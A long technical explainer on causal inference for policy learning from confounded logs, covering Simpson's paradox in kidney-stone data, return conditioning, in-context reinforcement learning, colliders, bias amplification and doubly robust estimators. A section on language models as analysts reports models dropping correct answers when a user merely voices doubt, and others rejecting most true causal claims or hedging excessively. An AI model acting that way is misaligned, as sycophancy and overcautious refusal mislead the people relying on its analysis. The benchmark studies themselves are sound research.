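Ortega and colleagues argue that asking for a high return causes the same error as self-delusion, because choosing the goal is an action. The return depends partly on the hidden variable, so conditioning on a high return shifts the model's probabilities for that variable, even though asking for a good result can't have changed it. In the frog game, a model asked for a prize gives each box a probability of 1/2 and predicts a prize in either. In the kidney stone data, 51% of all patients had small stones, but 56% of cured patients did (315 of 562). A model asked for an action that goes with "cured" is choosing for a group with more small stones than the patients who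 will actually arrive. Doctors treated small stones mostly by puncture, so this biases the model toward puncture.

Return conditioning can also fail when nothing about the world is hidden. In a game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the players in the log chose at random. One game in eight was then a win that began with a diamond, and one in four was a win that began with a heart, so a model conditioned on winning starts with a diamond only a third of the time. If it does start with a diamond, it will play two more, because no other continuation wins. The model usually gets the first move wrong because its probabilities reflect what the random players would have done next, not what it would do itself.

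Retraining helps here too. Each time the model trains on its own winning games, its odds of starting with a diamond double, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy, provided the original policy gave every action some chance in every state. They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining.

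Improvement can be very slow when the actions have similar results. The return-conditioned learner gave 48.6% of patients surgery, and each round from there would multiply the odds of surgery by 0.833/0.779, or about 1.07. It would take about 34 rounds of treating patients before 90% of them got surgery, the better treatment.

### Reading a log at run time

*In-context reinforcement learning* trains a transformer on logs from many tasks, then has it act in a new task without updating its weights. The transformer chooses actions based on a log from the new task, which it either receives or builds up as it acts. For example, a model trained on the records of many hospitals might receive those of another. Both the training logs and the new log can be confounded, and how the model handles this depends on the target it learned to predict.

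Algorithm Distillation trains on logged actions from the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning algorithms. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer trains on optimal actions, which someone has to supply for every training task. Two newer methods are meant for logs of mediocre decisions, where neither complete learning histories nor optimal actions are available. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains on logged actions but weights each one by exp(advantage/η). The advantage is how much better the action's expected result is than the behaviour policy's average, and a smaller η favours high-advantage actions more strongly. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains on the same value targets as Q-learning.

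We can work out what each target would lead to if the training hospitals were confounded in the same way as the original one, none of them recorded stone size, and the model fitted its targets exactly:

| Training target | Share of patients sent to puncture |
|---|---|
| Logged actions | 50% |
| Logged actions weighted by advantage, η = 1 | 51% |
| Logged actions weighted by advantage, η = 0.1 | 61% |
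| Logged actions weighted by advantage, η = 0.01 | 99% |
| Value targets | 100% |
| Optimal actions | 0% |

Dong and colleagues used η = 1 and recommend a smaller value when the behaviour policy is poor. That advice is sensible for an unconfounded log, but here a smaller value makes the policy worse.

Training a model to predict optimal actions is the most promising way to teach it adjustment. If the logs include stone size and the training hospitals have different case mixes, a model that compares pooled cure rates will often predict the wrong action. Comparing cure rates within each stone size gives better predictions, so training favours adjustment. Value targets can also work when stone size is part of the state, as they did for the value-based learner. Logged actions can't teach adjustment, because the model learns to predict whatever the doctor did, whether or not it worked.

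If stone size is missing from the log, optimal labels help only to the extent that the training hospitals resemble the new one. Hospital A and Hospital B produce the same log with opposite labels, so a model can at best learn how common each kind of hospital was in training. Obtaining the optimal labels also requires a simulator or a trial for each training task.

Both of the newer papers build an assumption about confounding into their set-up without making it explicit in their main theorems. Lin and colleagues assume bounded rewards and logs that cover whatever an optimal policy would do. The kidney-stone records satisfy both conditions, whether or not they include stone size. But Lin and colleagues define a policy as choosing actions from the recorded history and the current state, which rules out a doctor who reacts to something unrecorded. Dong and colleagues allow the behaviour policy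 to depend on the identity of the task, which the log may not show. However, their guarantee of improvement is for a policy that receives the task's identity as an input, as if the confounder were recorded, whereas in practice the transformer has to infer it.

Their experiments give only indirect evidence about confounded logs. In both papers' bandit problems, which resemble the slot machine above, the logged actions either were random or depended on rewards that the log contained. Dong and colleagues' Dark Room task is closer to the confounded case. An agent has to find an unmarked goal on a 10 × 10 grid. The training logs mix random moves with those of an optimal policy, which heads straight for the goal, so the goal influenced both the actions and the rewards but wasn't in the log. Their model kept improving over 40 episodes on new goals, and it overtook both Algorithm Distillation and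 the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

This is encouraging, but Dark Room is an easy case, because reaching the goal once shows where it is. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to do little harm when observations are that informative. Measuring the harm from confounding would also require logs from a policy that didn't know the goal. Lin and colleagues compare random logs with expert ones and report that random logs can produce the better model in some navigation tasks. They attribute this to wider coverage of states and actions. But random actions are also unconfounded, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from coverage and how much from the lack of confounding.

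### What a log can teach about experimenting

A model trained only on logs can still learn to experiment if the agent that produced the logs had to experiment. The learning histories used in Algorithm Distillation come from an algorithm that starts with no information about its task. Its actions depend only on its past observations, all of which are in the log. P(a | θ, history) is therefore the same for every θ and cancels out of Bayes' rule. Treating the model's own actions as evidence then gives the same result as treating them as interventions, so the model can copy the exploration without self-delusion.

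Experts' logs are worse for this purpose, however well the experts performed. The padlock experts never needed a second attempt, so their games contain no example of what to do after a wrong guess. Checking what the demonstrators knew that the logs don't contain is therefore useful when choosing logs for pre-training, as well as checking how good their results were.

Expert logs can be enough to train an agent that explores, if the causal model is correct. In the slot-machine runs where past pulls counted as interventions, the model tried several arms before settling on the best one, although the expert never needed to search. Ortega and colleagues show that treating past actions as interventions amounts to Thompson sampling, a standard method of exploration. The agent draws a value of θ from its current probabilities, does what the expert would do for that value, and updates the probabilities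 from the result.

### Language models as analysts

People also use language models to analyse logged data, and a wrong analysis can put the reversal into a policy, as a confounded learner can. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that tests language models for 15 kinds of mistake in causal inference. One is Simpson's paradox, for which the benchmark has five simulated data sets of more than 500 rows each. In a typical one, the columns are age group, drug and recovery, and the drug looks beneficial overall but is harmful in both age groups.

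Each question comes in five versions. The easiest names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The middle version mentions only "relevant confounders", and the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Du and colleagues had ten models answer both directly from the raw rows and by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric that gave full marks for identifying the confounder, describing the effect in each subgroup and saying that the pooled comparison was misleading.

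The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the five levels of hinting. The last two columns combine Simpson's paradox with selection bias, where looking only at selected cases creates a false association.

| Model | Simpson's paradox, direct | Both pitfalls, direct | Both pitfalls, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 36.6 | 25.9 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
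| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 18.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4 | 17.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.0 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 24.0 | 16.4 | 22.5 |

The direct scores are low, averaging 30.6 for Simpson's paradox, partly because it is hard to count hundreds of rows without a calculator. Code helped seven of the ten models, GPT-4.1 most of all, but the three smallest did worse with it. Du and colleagues found that models lost points when their code often failed to run, and that one chance to fix the error could bring them back to about their direct scores. It usually makes sense to let a language model run code for this work.

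Hints also made a large difference. Across all 15 pitfalls, o4-mini's score with code fell from 56.7 on the easiest questions to 32.8 on the hardest, and its direct score fell from 60.7 to 17.8. An answer can reach the right conclusion and still lose marks for leaving out part of the explanation, so these scores aren't accuracy rates. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do.

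Two smaller tests in the same paper suggest what to check for in any model. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. In the other test, on success rates for Dutch research grants, some models brought up Simpson's paradox where a careful analysis finds none, so a model that mentions the paradox hasn't necessarily checked for it.

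*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.2, and four older ones. The test uses 454 short written cases, so it measures judgement about causal claims, not data analysis. On the simplest cases, GPT-5.2 rejected every false causal claim and accepted 90% of the true ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the false claims but accepted only 40% of the true ones. On questions about interventions, GPT-5.2 initially answered 87.8% correctly. When the user expressed doubt without giving a reason, it abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers, compared with 75.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

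GPT-5.2 did much worse on counterfactual questions, where 92% of its responses were that the answer depended on missing information. It is hard to know how much to trust this figure, because in Chang's own breakdown of the model's errors on these questions, excessive hedging accounts for only 15%.

### Noticing a column that isn't there

In the Simpson's paradox questions in CausalPitfalls, the confounder is always one of the columns in the data, so even the hardest version only requires the model to notice that column and adjust for it. Suspecting that an important variable is missing is a different skill. Nothing in the data points to the missing variable, so the model has to consider how people chose the actions and what they might have known. Du and colleagues list unrecorded confounders among the topics for future versions.

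The kidney-stone records can test both skills. They appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognise them. It is best to change the names of the treatments and the variable, and to multiply all the counts by ten so that chance isn't a reasonable explanation for the differences. Then ask which treatment is better, without hints, in three versions:

| What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|
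| All the columns, and a note that doctors chose the treatment after examining the stone | Surgery, by 5.4 points |
| The same note, but no column for stone size | The records can't settle it |
| No column for stone size, and a note that a coin toss decided each treatment | Puncture, by 4.6 points |

The top row tests adjustment. The other two rows have to be used together, because a model could get the middle one right by always warning about hidden confounders, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did well on false claims by rejecting most claims. Those two rows have the same data and differ only in the note, so a model that gives the same answer to both isn't taking into account how the treatments were chosen.

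## Deciding which variables to condition on

Splitting the kidney-stone records by stone size gave the right comparison because each stone had its size before anyone chose a treatment. Splitting by something that the treatment changed would have given the wrong comparison, even with the same counts. Whoever trains a policy therefore has to choose which variables to *condition on*, meaning which ones to hold fixed when comparing actions. That choice depends on how the records came about, which the counts don't show.

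### The same counts with a different column

In an imaginary Hospital C, a coin toss decides each patient's treatment. The staff measure blood pressure the day after treatment, and blood pressure affects whether the patient recovers. By coincidence, the counts match the original table:

| | Normal blood pressure afterwards | High blood pressure afterwards | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
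| Puncture | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Surgery still has the better cure rate at each level of blood pressure. But the coin made the two groups alike before treatment, apart from chance differences, so the treatments must have caused the difference in blood pressure. It was normal in 77% of patients after puncture and in only 25% after surgery. The pooled figures include this benefit and correctly put puncture ahead by 4.6 points. The adjustment formula would wrongly put surgery ahead by 5.4 points, because it weights the cure rates as if 51% of patients would have normal blood pressure after either treatment.

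The earlier breakdown of the pooled gap, −4.6 ≈ +4.8 − 9.4, also changes its meaning. With stone size, the −9.4 came from surgery's harder cases and had to come out of the comparison. In Hospital C it is the harm that surgery does by way of blood pressure, so it has to stay in. (This assumes that nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery.)

Lindley and Novick made this point in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979 report, 1981 journal article) with two stories about the same numbers. In the medical story, 50% of patients recovered with a treatment and 40% without it, but among both men and women, untreated patients recovered ten percentage points more often. Lindley and Novick would withhold the treatment. The farming story replaces treated and untreated patients with white and black varieties of a plant, recovery with high yield, and sex with height. Here they would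 plant the white variety, which had a high yield ten points more often overall but ten points less often among both tall and short plants.

They explained the difference by which recorded cases a new case resembles. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that the difference depends on causal structure: a plant's variety affects its height, but a treatment doesn't affect a patient's sex. He adds that the causal graphs for these two kinds of case can generate exactly the same distributions, so no statistical test on the three columns can show which graph is correct.

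### The back-door criterion

The *back-door criterion* is a rule for checking, from a causal graph, whether adjusting for a set of variables is enough to estimate the effect of an action X on an outcome Y. A path is any route between X and Y along the arrows, regardless of their direction. If every arrow points forwards from X to Y, the path carries part of the effect. If the path begins with an arrow into X, it is a back-door path, and any association it carries is not an effect of X.

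A set of variables Z meets the criterion if:

1. X does not affect any variable in Z, directly or indirectly, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The adjustment formula, with strata defined by Z, gives the effect of X on Y if Z meets two conditions. Z must contain no descendants of X, and X must be independent of Y given Z (written X ⫫ Y | Z) in the graph that remains after removing the arrows out of X.

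Conditioning on B blocks the paths A → B → C and A ← B → C. The path A → B ← C is already blocked without conditioning, because B is a *collider*, a common effect of A and C. Conditioning on B, or on anything B affects, opens this path.

To see the criterion at work, suppose the kidney-stone patients come from several hospitals. A hospital's equipment affects both the treatment it favours and whether it scans patients beforehand. Doctors also scan frail patients more often. Frail patients recover less often, but frailty doesn't affect the choice of treatment. Blood pressure depends on treatment, as in Hospital C, and stone size affects both treatment and recovery. The graph has four paths from treatment to cure:

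| Path | What it carries | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| treatment → cure | Part of the effect | Leave it open |
| treatment → blood pressure → cure | Part of the effect | Leave it open |
| treatment ← stone size → cure | Confounding | Condition on stone size |
| treatment ← equipment → scan ← frailty → cure | Nothing, because the scan blocks it | Leave it alone |

Stone size alone meets the criterion. Adding blood pressure breaks condition 1. Adding the scan breaks condition 2, because the scan is a collider and conditioning on it opens the last path. Adding frailty as well would block that path again.

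It is easy to condition on the scan by mistake because, like stone size, it comes before treatment and is associated with both treatment and cure. Pearl stresses that timing alone doesn't determine whether to condition on a variable, and the date of a record is an even worse guide. If a technician reads the stone's size off an old X-ray a week after the operation, the record still gives the size before treatment.

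Pearl suggests a way to check such reasoning without relying on the theory. One person writes a simulator that follows the graph and gives the simulated records to someone else, who decides from the graph what to condition on. They then run a randomised trial inside the simulator and see whether its result agrees with the answer from the records. This tests the reasoning from the graph, but not whether the graph is right.

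### The sure-thing argument

If surgery is better for both small and large stones, it seems obvious that it must be better for a patient whose stone nobody has measured. The statistician Leonard Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. In his example, retold by Pearl (2016) in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, a businessman would buy a property whether the Democrats or the Republicans won the next presidential election, so he should buy it now.

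The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a flaw by changing the election to one for mayor. Suppose buying the property would help the Democratic candidate, who would be a disaster for the city. Buying could then be a good deal once either candidate had won, but a terrible one before the election, because it makes the bad result more likely.

The formula for an effect shows what the principle needs:

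P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P(z | do(a))

If the action doesn't change how cases are spread over the strata, P(z | do(a)) is the same P(z) for every action, and for two actions a and b

P(y | do(a)) − P(y | do(b)) = Σ_z [P(y | do(a), z) − P(y | do(b), z)] P(z)

When a is better in every stratum, every term on the right is positive or zero, so a must be better overall. This argument applies to stone size before treatment, which no treatment can change, but not to blood pressure in Hospital C, which the treatment changes.

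Jeffrey's fix was to require that the strata be statistically independent of the action. Pearl calls this overkill, because it would rule out the kidney-stone records, where doctors chose treatments by stone size. It is enough that the action doesn't *cause* a change in the strata.

A betting game by Colin Blyth shows the difference between choosing a record and choosing a treatment. You choose surgery or puncture, draw records at random until you reach a patient who had that treatment, and bet that the patient recovered. Puncture is the better bet, at 82.6% against 78.0%, even though surgery has the better record for both small and large stones. Choosing puncture instead of surgery raises the chance of drawing a patient with a small stone from 25% to 77%, but giving a new patient a puncture doesn't change the size of their stone.

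The sure-thing argument also requires causal effects within each stratum, and the differences in the table are causal only if stone size was the only confounder.

### Consequences of the action

A *mediator* is a variable through which the action affects the outcome, like blood pressure in Hospital C. Conditioning on it removes the part of the effect that passes through it. If all of puncture's benefit came from lower blood pressure, comparing patients with the same blood pressure would show no benefit. *On Policy Recommendations from Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) warns that an analyst who includes enough mediators can make almost any effect look like zero.

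The term "omitted variable bias" encourages this mistake. A regression coefficient changes when the analyst leaves out a variable that helps predict the outcome and correlates with another predictor. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, points out that mediators and colliders meet both conditions, just as confounders do. A large change in the estimate after adding a variable is therefore not evidence that the variable should be included.

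Blood pressure may still belong in the agent's state when it chooses a second treatment, but the agent shouldn't hold it fixed when estimating the value of the first. If doctors used blood pressure to choose the second treatment, it is both a consequence of the first treatment and a confounder of the second, and simple stratification no longer works.

### Common effects of two causes

Two fair coin tosses are independent, but once you learn that at least one landed tails, heads on one guarantees tails on the other. Conditioning on a collider creates an association in the same way. This is called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it for hospital data in 1946. Suppose two diseases each affect 10% of people independently, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Among its patients, 10% of those with the second disease also have the first,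 compared with 100% of those without it, so each disease seems to protect against the other. This can happen even if the analysis doesn't explicitly condition on a collider, because a log that contains only admitted patients, completed purchases or flagged transactions is already conditioned on whatever got those cases into it.

In the low-birth-weight paradox, babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight and to die in infancy, but among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked have had the lower death rate. A likely explanation is that low weight has other causes, including serious birth defects. Smoking may be the whole reason a smoker's baby has a low weight, while a non-smoker's low-weight baby is more likely to have one of the deadlier conditions. Birth weight may also be a mediator, in which case conditioning on it hides some of the harm from smoking.

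*Prespecification of Structure for Optimizing Data Collection and Research Transparency* (2022) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know how class size affects maths scores and considers conditioning on language scores. Class size also affects language scores, and an unrecorded factor, perhaps general ability, affects both subjects. If small classes raise language scores, a pupil in a small class will tend to have less of that ability than a pupil in a large class with the same language score. Conditioning on language scores would therefore make small classes look worse for maths than they are.

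Statisticians still disagree about colliders that come before the action, such as the scan. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes a long-standing controversy over the "pretreatment criterion", by which many researchers condition on every pre-treatment variable they have. Pearl's graphs show that this rule can create bias where there was none. But the bias from a variable like the scan passes through four arrows, which usually makes it weak. In a linear model where every arrow has a standardised strength of 0.5, conditioning on the scan creates a bias of about 0.07 in size, while leaving out an ordinary confounder with arrows of the same strength creates one of 0.25. If it is unclear whether a pre-treatment variable is a collider like the scan or a confounder, conditioning on it is usually the smaller risk.

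### Variables that affect only the action

Suppose two hospitals treat equal numbers of patients and neither records stone size. In each hospital, half the patients have small stones and half have large ones. Hospital 1 is well equipped for surgery and gives it to 60% of small-stone patients and all large-stone patients. Hospital 2 gives it to no small-stone patients and 40% of large-stone patients. Cure rates depend only on treatment and stone size, as in the original table, so surgery is better by an average of 5.3 percentage points in each hospital.

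| | Small stones among surgery patients | Small stones among puncture patients | Puncture's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 30% | 70% | 2.3 points |
| Hospital 1 | 37.5% | 100% | 6.1 points |
| Hospital 2 | 0% | 62.5% | 6.9 points |

The pooled comparison is wrong, but comparing patients within the same hospital is worse. Some of the variation in treatment came from differences between hospitals that were unrelated to the patients' stones. Holding the hospital fixed removes this harmless variation, so stone size accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

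This is *bias amplification*. With a linear model, the bias before and after conditioning on such a variable Z is

- before: β_u γ_u σ_u² / σ_a²
- after: β_u γ_u σ_u² / (σ_a² − γ_z² σ_z²)

Here u is the unrecorded confounder, β_u is its effect on the outcome, γ_u and γ_z are the effects of u and Z on the action, and the σ² terms are variances, with σ_a² for the action. Conditioning on Z shrinks the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. If Z explains three quarters of the variance in the action, the bias quadruples. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) finds that conditioning is most dangerous for variables that predict the action strongly and the outcome weakly.

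Many analysts nevertheless choose variables by how well they predict the action. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) criticises this habit and argues that modelling the outcome is much safer. This matters when an algorithm selects the features for a propensity model, because the hospital would be among the best predictors of the action. If stone size *were* recorded, conditioning on the hospital as well would add no bias, but it would leave fewer patients to compare. For example, every patient with a large stone in Hospital 1 had surgery.

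### How the sign can flip again

Adding variables one at a time doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the truth. The table below splits the real kidney-stone counts again, by an invented record of whether an experienced surgeon was available.

| Stone size | Experienced surgeon | Surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Available | 78/80 (98%) | 148/150 (99%) |
| Small | Not available | 3/7 (43%) | 86/120 (72%) |
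| Large | Available | 180/200 (90%) | 28/30 (93%) |
| Large | Not available | 12/63 (19%) | 27/50 (54%) |

For each stone size, the counts add up to those in the original table, where surgery had the higher success rate. After the split, puncture has the higher rate in all four rows, and adjusting for both variables gives it a lead of about 12 percentage points. If the split were real and the surgeon's availability were a confounder, puncture would be the better treatment.

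Dai and Wang show that such splits can continue indefinitely. They draw the successes and failures under each action as an arrow whose slope represents the success rate. Any arrow is the sum of a shallower one and a steeper one, and choosing these suitably for each action reverses the comparison in both new strata. In their example, one action succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%. After the first split, the rates are 20% against 35% in one stratum and 89% against 94% in the other. Splitting on a second variable reverses both of these comparisons, and splitting on a third reverses the resulting four, so three variables produce seven reversals.

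Pearl gives an example that adds five variables to a causal graph in a fixed order. Some of them block an open path and others open a blocked one, so the right answer alternates between the table split by the newest variable and the table without that split. In this example, it isn't safe to stop adding variables when the estimate stops changing, or to keep going until every available column has been used.

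Tables that show Simpson's paradox are easy to invent but seem to be much less common by chance. For a table with two actions, two outcomes and two strata, Pavlides and Perlman presented a proof that probabilities picked uniformly at random produce a full reversal one time in 60. Doctors don't pick treatments at random, so this figure can't be applied to a real log.

### Automatic searches for strata

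Software can search many columns for a split that reverses a comparison. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) presents a two-stage method for building a decision tree, meant for people without training in causal inference.

The first stage splits the cases into groups to make treated and untreated cases within each group more alike. At each step, it makes the split that most reduces the *kernel distance* between the two sets of cases, a measure that is zero only when their recorded variables have the same distribution. The second stage splits a balanced group further if giving the subgroups different treatments raises the estimated average outcome.

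Teng and Lin tested the method on voting records from Michigan, which they altered so that household size and year of birth influenced who received a letter encouraging them to vote. They also made the letter's effect depend on sex and past voting. With moderate or strong alterations, the tree found all four variables, while a combination of two older methods missed some. In simulations where the treatment had the same effect on everyone, the tree's groups were better balanced than those of the other trees, although one competitor estimated the effects more accurately.

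Teng and Lin's main example with real data compares 185 men in a 1970s job-training programme with 429 men from a national survey. Overall, the participants earned slightly less afterwards than the survey men. The tree splits the men by whether they were Black and then by earlier earnings, and the estimated effect is positive in all three groups. This looks like a reversal, but the 95% confidence intervals for the whole sample and for each group all include zero. Their conclusion that the programme seems to benefit all three groups is stronger than these intervals support.

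A more basic limit is that the first stage uses only the recorded variables and the treatment. Blood pressure in Hospital C is exactly as unbalanced between the treatments as stone size was, so the algorithm would wrongly split on blood pressure just as it would correctly split on stone size. It could also split on the hospital in the bias-amplification example. Teng and Lin explicitly assume that the user supplies only confounders or variables that change the size of the effect, leaves out colliders, and has no unrecorded confounders. The method can find useful strata only after someone has decided which variables are suitable.

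### When asthma looked protective

A model can also go wrong because the log leaves out the treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma *lowered* the risk of death.

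Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous, so they usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The extra care brought these patients' death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The rule that asthma patients were at lower risk was therefore correct under the doctors' usual care, but using it to decide to send them home could have killed people.

Suppose 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it, and 95% receive it. Their recorded death rate is then about 7%. If other patients die at a rate of 11%, a model that doesn't include treatment as a variable ranks asthma patients as safer. A hospital that acted on this ranking would withdraw the intensive care that was keeping their death rate low, and the rate would rise to 25%.

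Asthma is a good variable to condition on here. The hospital needed P(death | do(home treatment), asthma), but the model estimated P(death | asthma) under the doctors' past choices. The project's neural network was more accurate than its logistic regression, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable type of model on the same data and found the asthma pattern again. A readable model has the advantage that an expert can delete such a term, but the expert must first recognise the pattern as wrong, and deleting it doesn't supply the missing 25%.

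### Questions to ask of each feature

For each feature that might go into an agent's state, it helps to ask three questions. Was it fixed before the action? Did the decision-maker see it and act on it? Does it affect the outcome by any route other than the action? The answers for the variables in the graph above are:

| Feature | Fixed before the action? | Did the decision-maker act on it? | Another route to the outcome? | Condition on it? |
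|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure the day after | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hospital's equipment | Yes | Yes | No | Not if a confounder may be missing |
| Frailty | Yes | No | Yes | Optional, but it can make the estimate more precise |
| Scan before treatment | Yes | No | No | No |

The people who made the decisions are the best source on whether they acted on a feature. Acting on it indirectly also counts, for example by following a nurse's recommendation that was based on it.

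A feature can be necessary for comparing the actions even if the agent won't have it when it acts. If the old records contain stone size but future patients' stones won't be measured, the agent can still average over the two sizes and choose surgery. If nobody can answer the questions for some feature, the agent can compare the actions with and without conditioning on it. The feature's role matters less if both comparisons favor the same action. If they don't, someone has to find out how the feature came about before the agent relies on either comparison.

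## Adjusting when the confounder was recorded

Suppose the hospitals' database records stone size, and the causal graph shows that it is the only variable that needs adjusting for. Averaging each treatment's cure rates across stone sizes, weighted by how common each size is among all patients, gives 83.3% for surgery and 77.9% for puncture. This is easy by hand with two stone sizes. Real logs may have dozens of variables, actions that hardly anyone took and decisions that depend on earlier ones, so the choice of method matters more.

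### Three routes to the same number

Averaging within strata, which Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, call standardisation, starts from an outcome model m(a, z), the predicted cure rate for treatment a in stratum z. The analyst fits the model to the patients who received a, uses it to predict a result for *every* patient, including those who received the other treatment, and averages the predictions:

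(1/n) Σ_i m(a, z_i)

This method is equivalent to the adjustment formula because it weights each stratum by its share of the population. It needs good predictions for every stratum.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* needs no outcome model. The analyst instead estimates e(a | z), the propensity of a in stratum z, and weights each patient who received a by its inverse:

(1/n) Σ_i 1[a_i = a] y_i / e(a | z_i)

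Here y_i is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, and 1[a_i = a] is 1 if patient i received treatment a and 0 if not. The propensities of surgery are 87/357 (about 24%) for small stones and 263/343 (about 77%) for large ones.

| Surgery patients | Treated | Cured | Propensity | Weight | Patients they stand for | Weighted cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 87 | 81 | 24.4% | 4.10 | 357 | 332.4 |
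| Large stones | 263 | 192 | 76.7% | 1.30 | 343 | 250.4 |

The weighted cures for surgery add up to 582.8 out of 700, or 83.3%. The same calculation for puncture gives 77.9%. Exact fractions are best here, because rounding the propensities to 24% and 77% would give 83.8% for surgery. Few surgery patients had small stones, so each one counts as about four people. After weighting, the surgery group has the same mix of stones as the whole population.

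The third method, the *doubly robust* estimator, starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

(1/n) Σ_i { m(a, z_i) + 1[a_i = a] (y_i − m(a, z_i)) / e(a | z_i) }

Suppose a bad outcome model ignores stone size and predicts a 78.0% cure rate for every surgery patient. It predicts 67.9 cures among the 87 small-stone operations, which is 13.1 too few, and 205.1 among the large-stone operations, which is 13.1 too many. These errors (actual minus predicted) cancel in the pooled data, but weighting changes them to +53.9 and −17.1. The net result is 36.8 extra cures per 700 patients, so the correction adds the missing 5.3 percentage points to the 78.0% estimate.

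The table shows the estimates for surgery when one or both models ignore stone size. A propensity model that ignores it gives every patient a 50% chance of surgery.

| Model that ignores stone size | Averaging predictions | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Outcome model | 78.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Propensity model | 83.3% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| Both | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

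The doubly robust estimate is right if either model is right. In practice both are usually a little wrong, and then it helps that the remaining bias is a product of the two errors:

bias = average over patients of (ê − e)/ê × (m̂ − m)

where ê and m̂ are the estimated versions of e and m. If every propensity is 10% too high and every predicted cure rate is 5 points too high, averaging the predictions is off by 5 points and weighting by 7.6, but the doubly robust estimate is off by less than half a point.

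### Choosing an estimator

Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 strata, more than there are patients, and a continuous variable such as age puts almost every patient in a separate stratum. The analyst can no longer read cure rates or propensities off a table and has to fit a model such as a regression. It then makes sense to model whichever process is better understood, the choice of action or the outcome. If software chose the actions, its designers may know the propensities exactly. If doctors chose them by a mixture of custom and judgement that is hard to pin down, predicting the outcome may be easier.

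When neither process is well understood, the doubly robust estimator is usually the best default. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, recommend fitting the two models on one part of the data and computing the final estimate on another, which guards against overfitting. The parts can then swap roles so that every record contributes to the final estimate. The method is still used, for example in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which computes doubly robust scores to learn policies for populations that may differ from the one in the log.

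Rare actions are a problem for any estimator that uses weights. Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, describe an action that a system takes 1% of the time. In 100 records, there is a 63% chance that it appears at least once, and a single appearance has a weight of 100. In 21 million records from the advertising company Criteo, they found one with a weight of 49,000. They estimated how many clicks a policy that chose advertisements at random would get per 10,000 displays. The estimate was 44.7 ± 2.1 on one part of the data and 52.6 ± 18.7 on the part that contained this record.

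A common fix is to *clip* the weights, replacing any weight above some ceiling with the ceiling. This makes the estimate less erratic but undoes part of the adjustment. With a ceiling of 2 on the kidney-stone weights, the estimates fall to 58.9% for surgery and 59.9% for puncture, so puncture is ahead again. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights brings the estimates back to a plausible 79.8% and 81.1%, but puncture is still ahead. The reversal returns for any ceiling below about 2.3, so anyone who clips should check whether the ranking changes with a higher ceiling.

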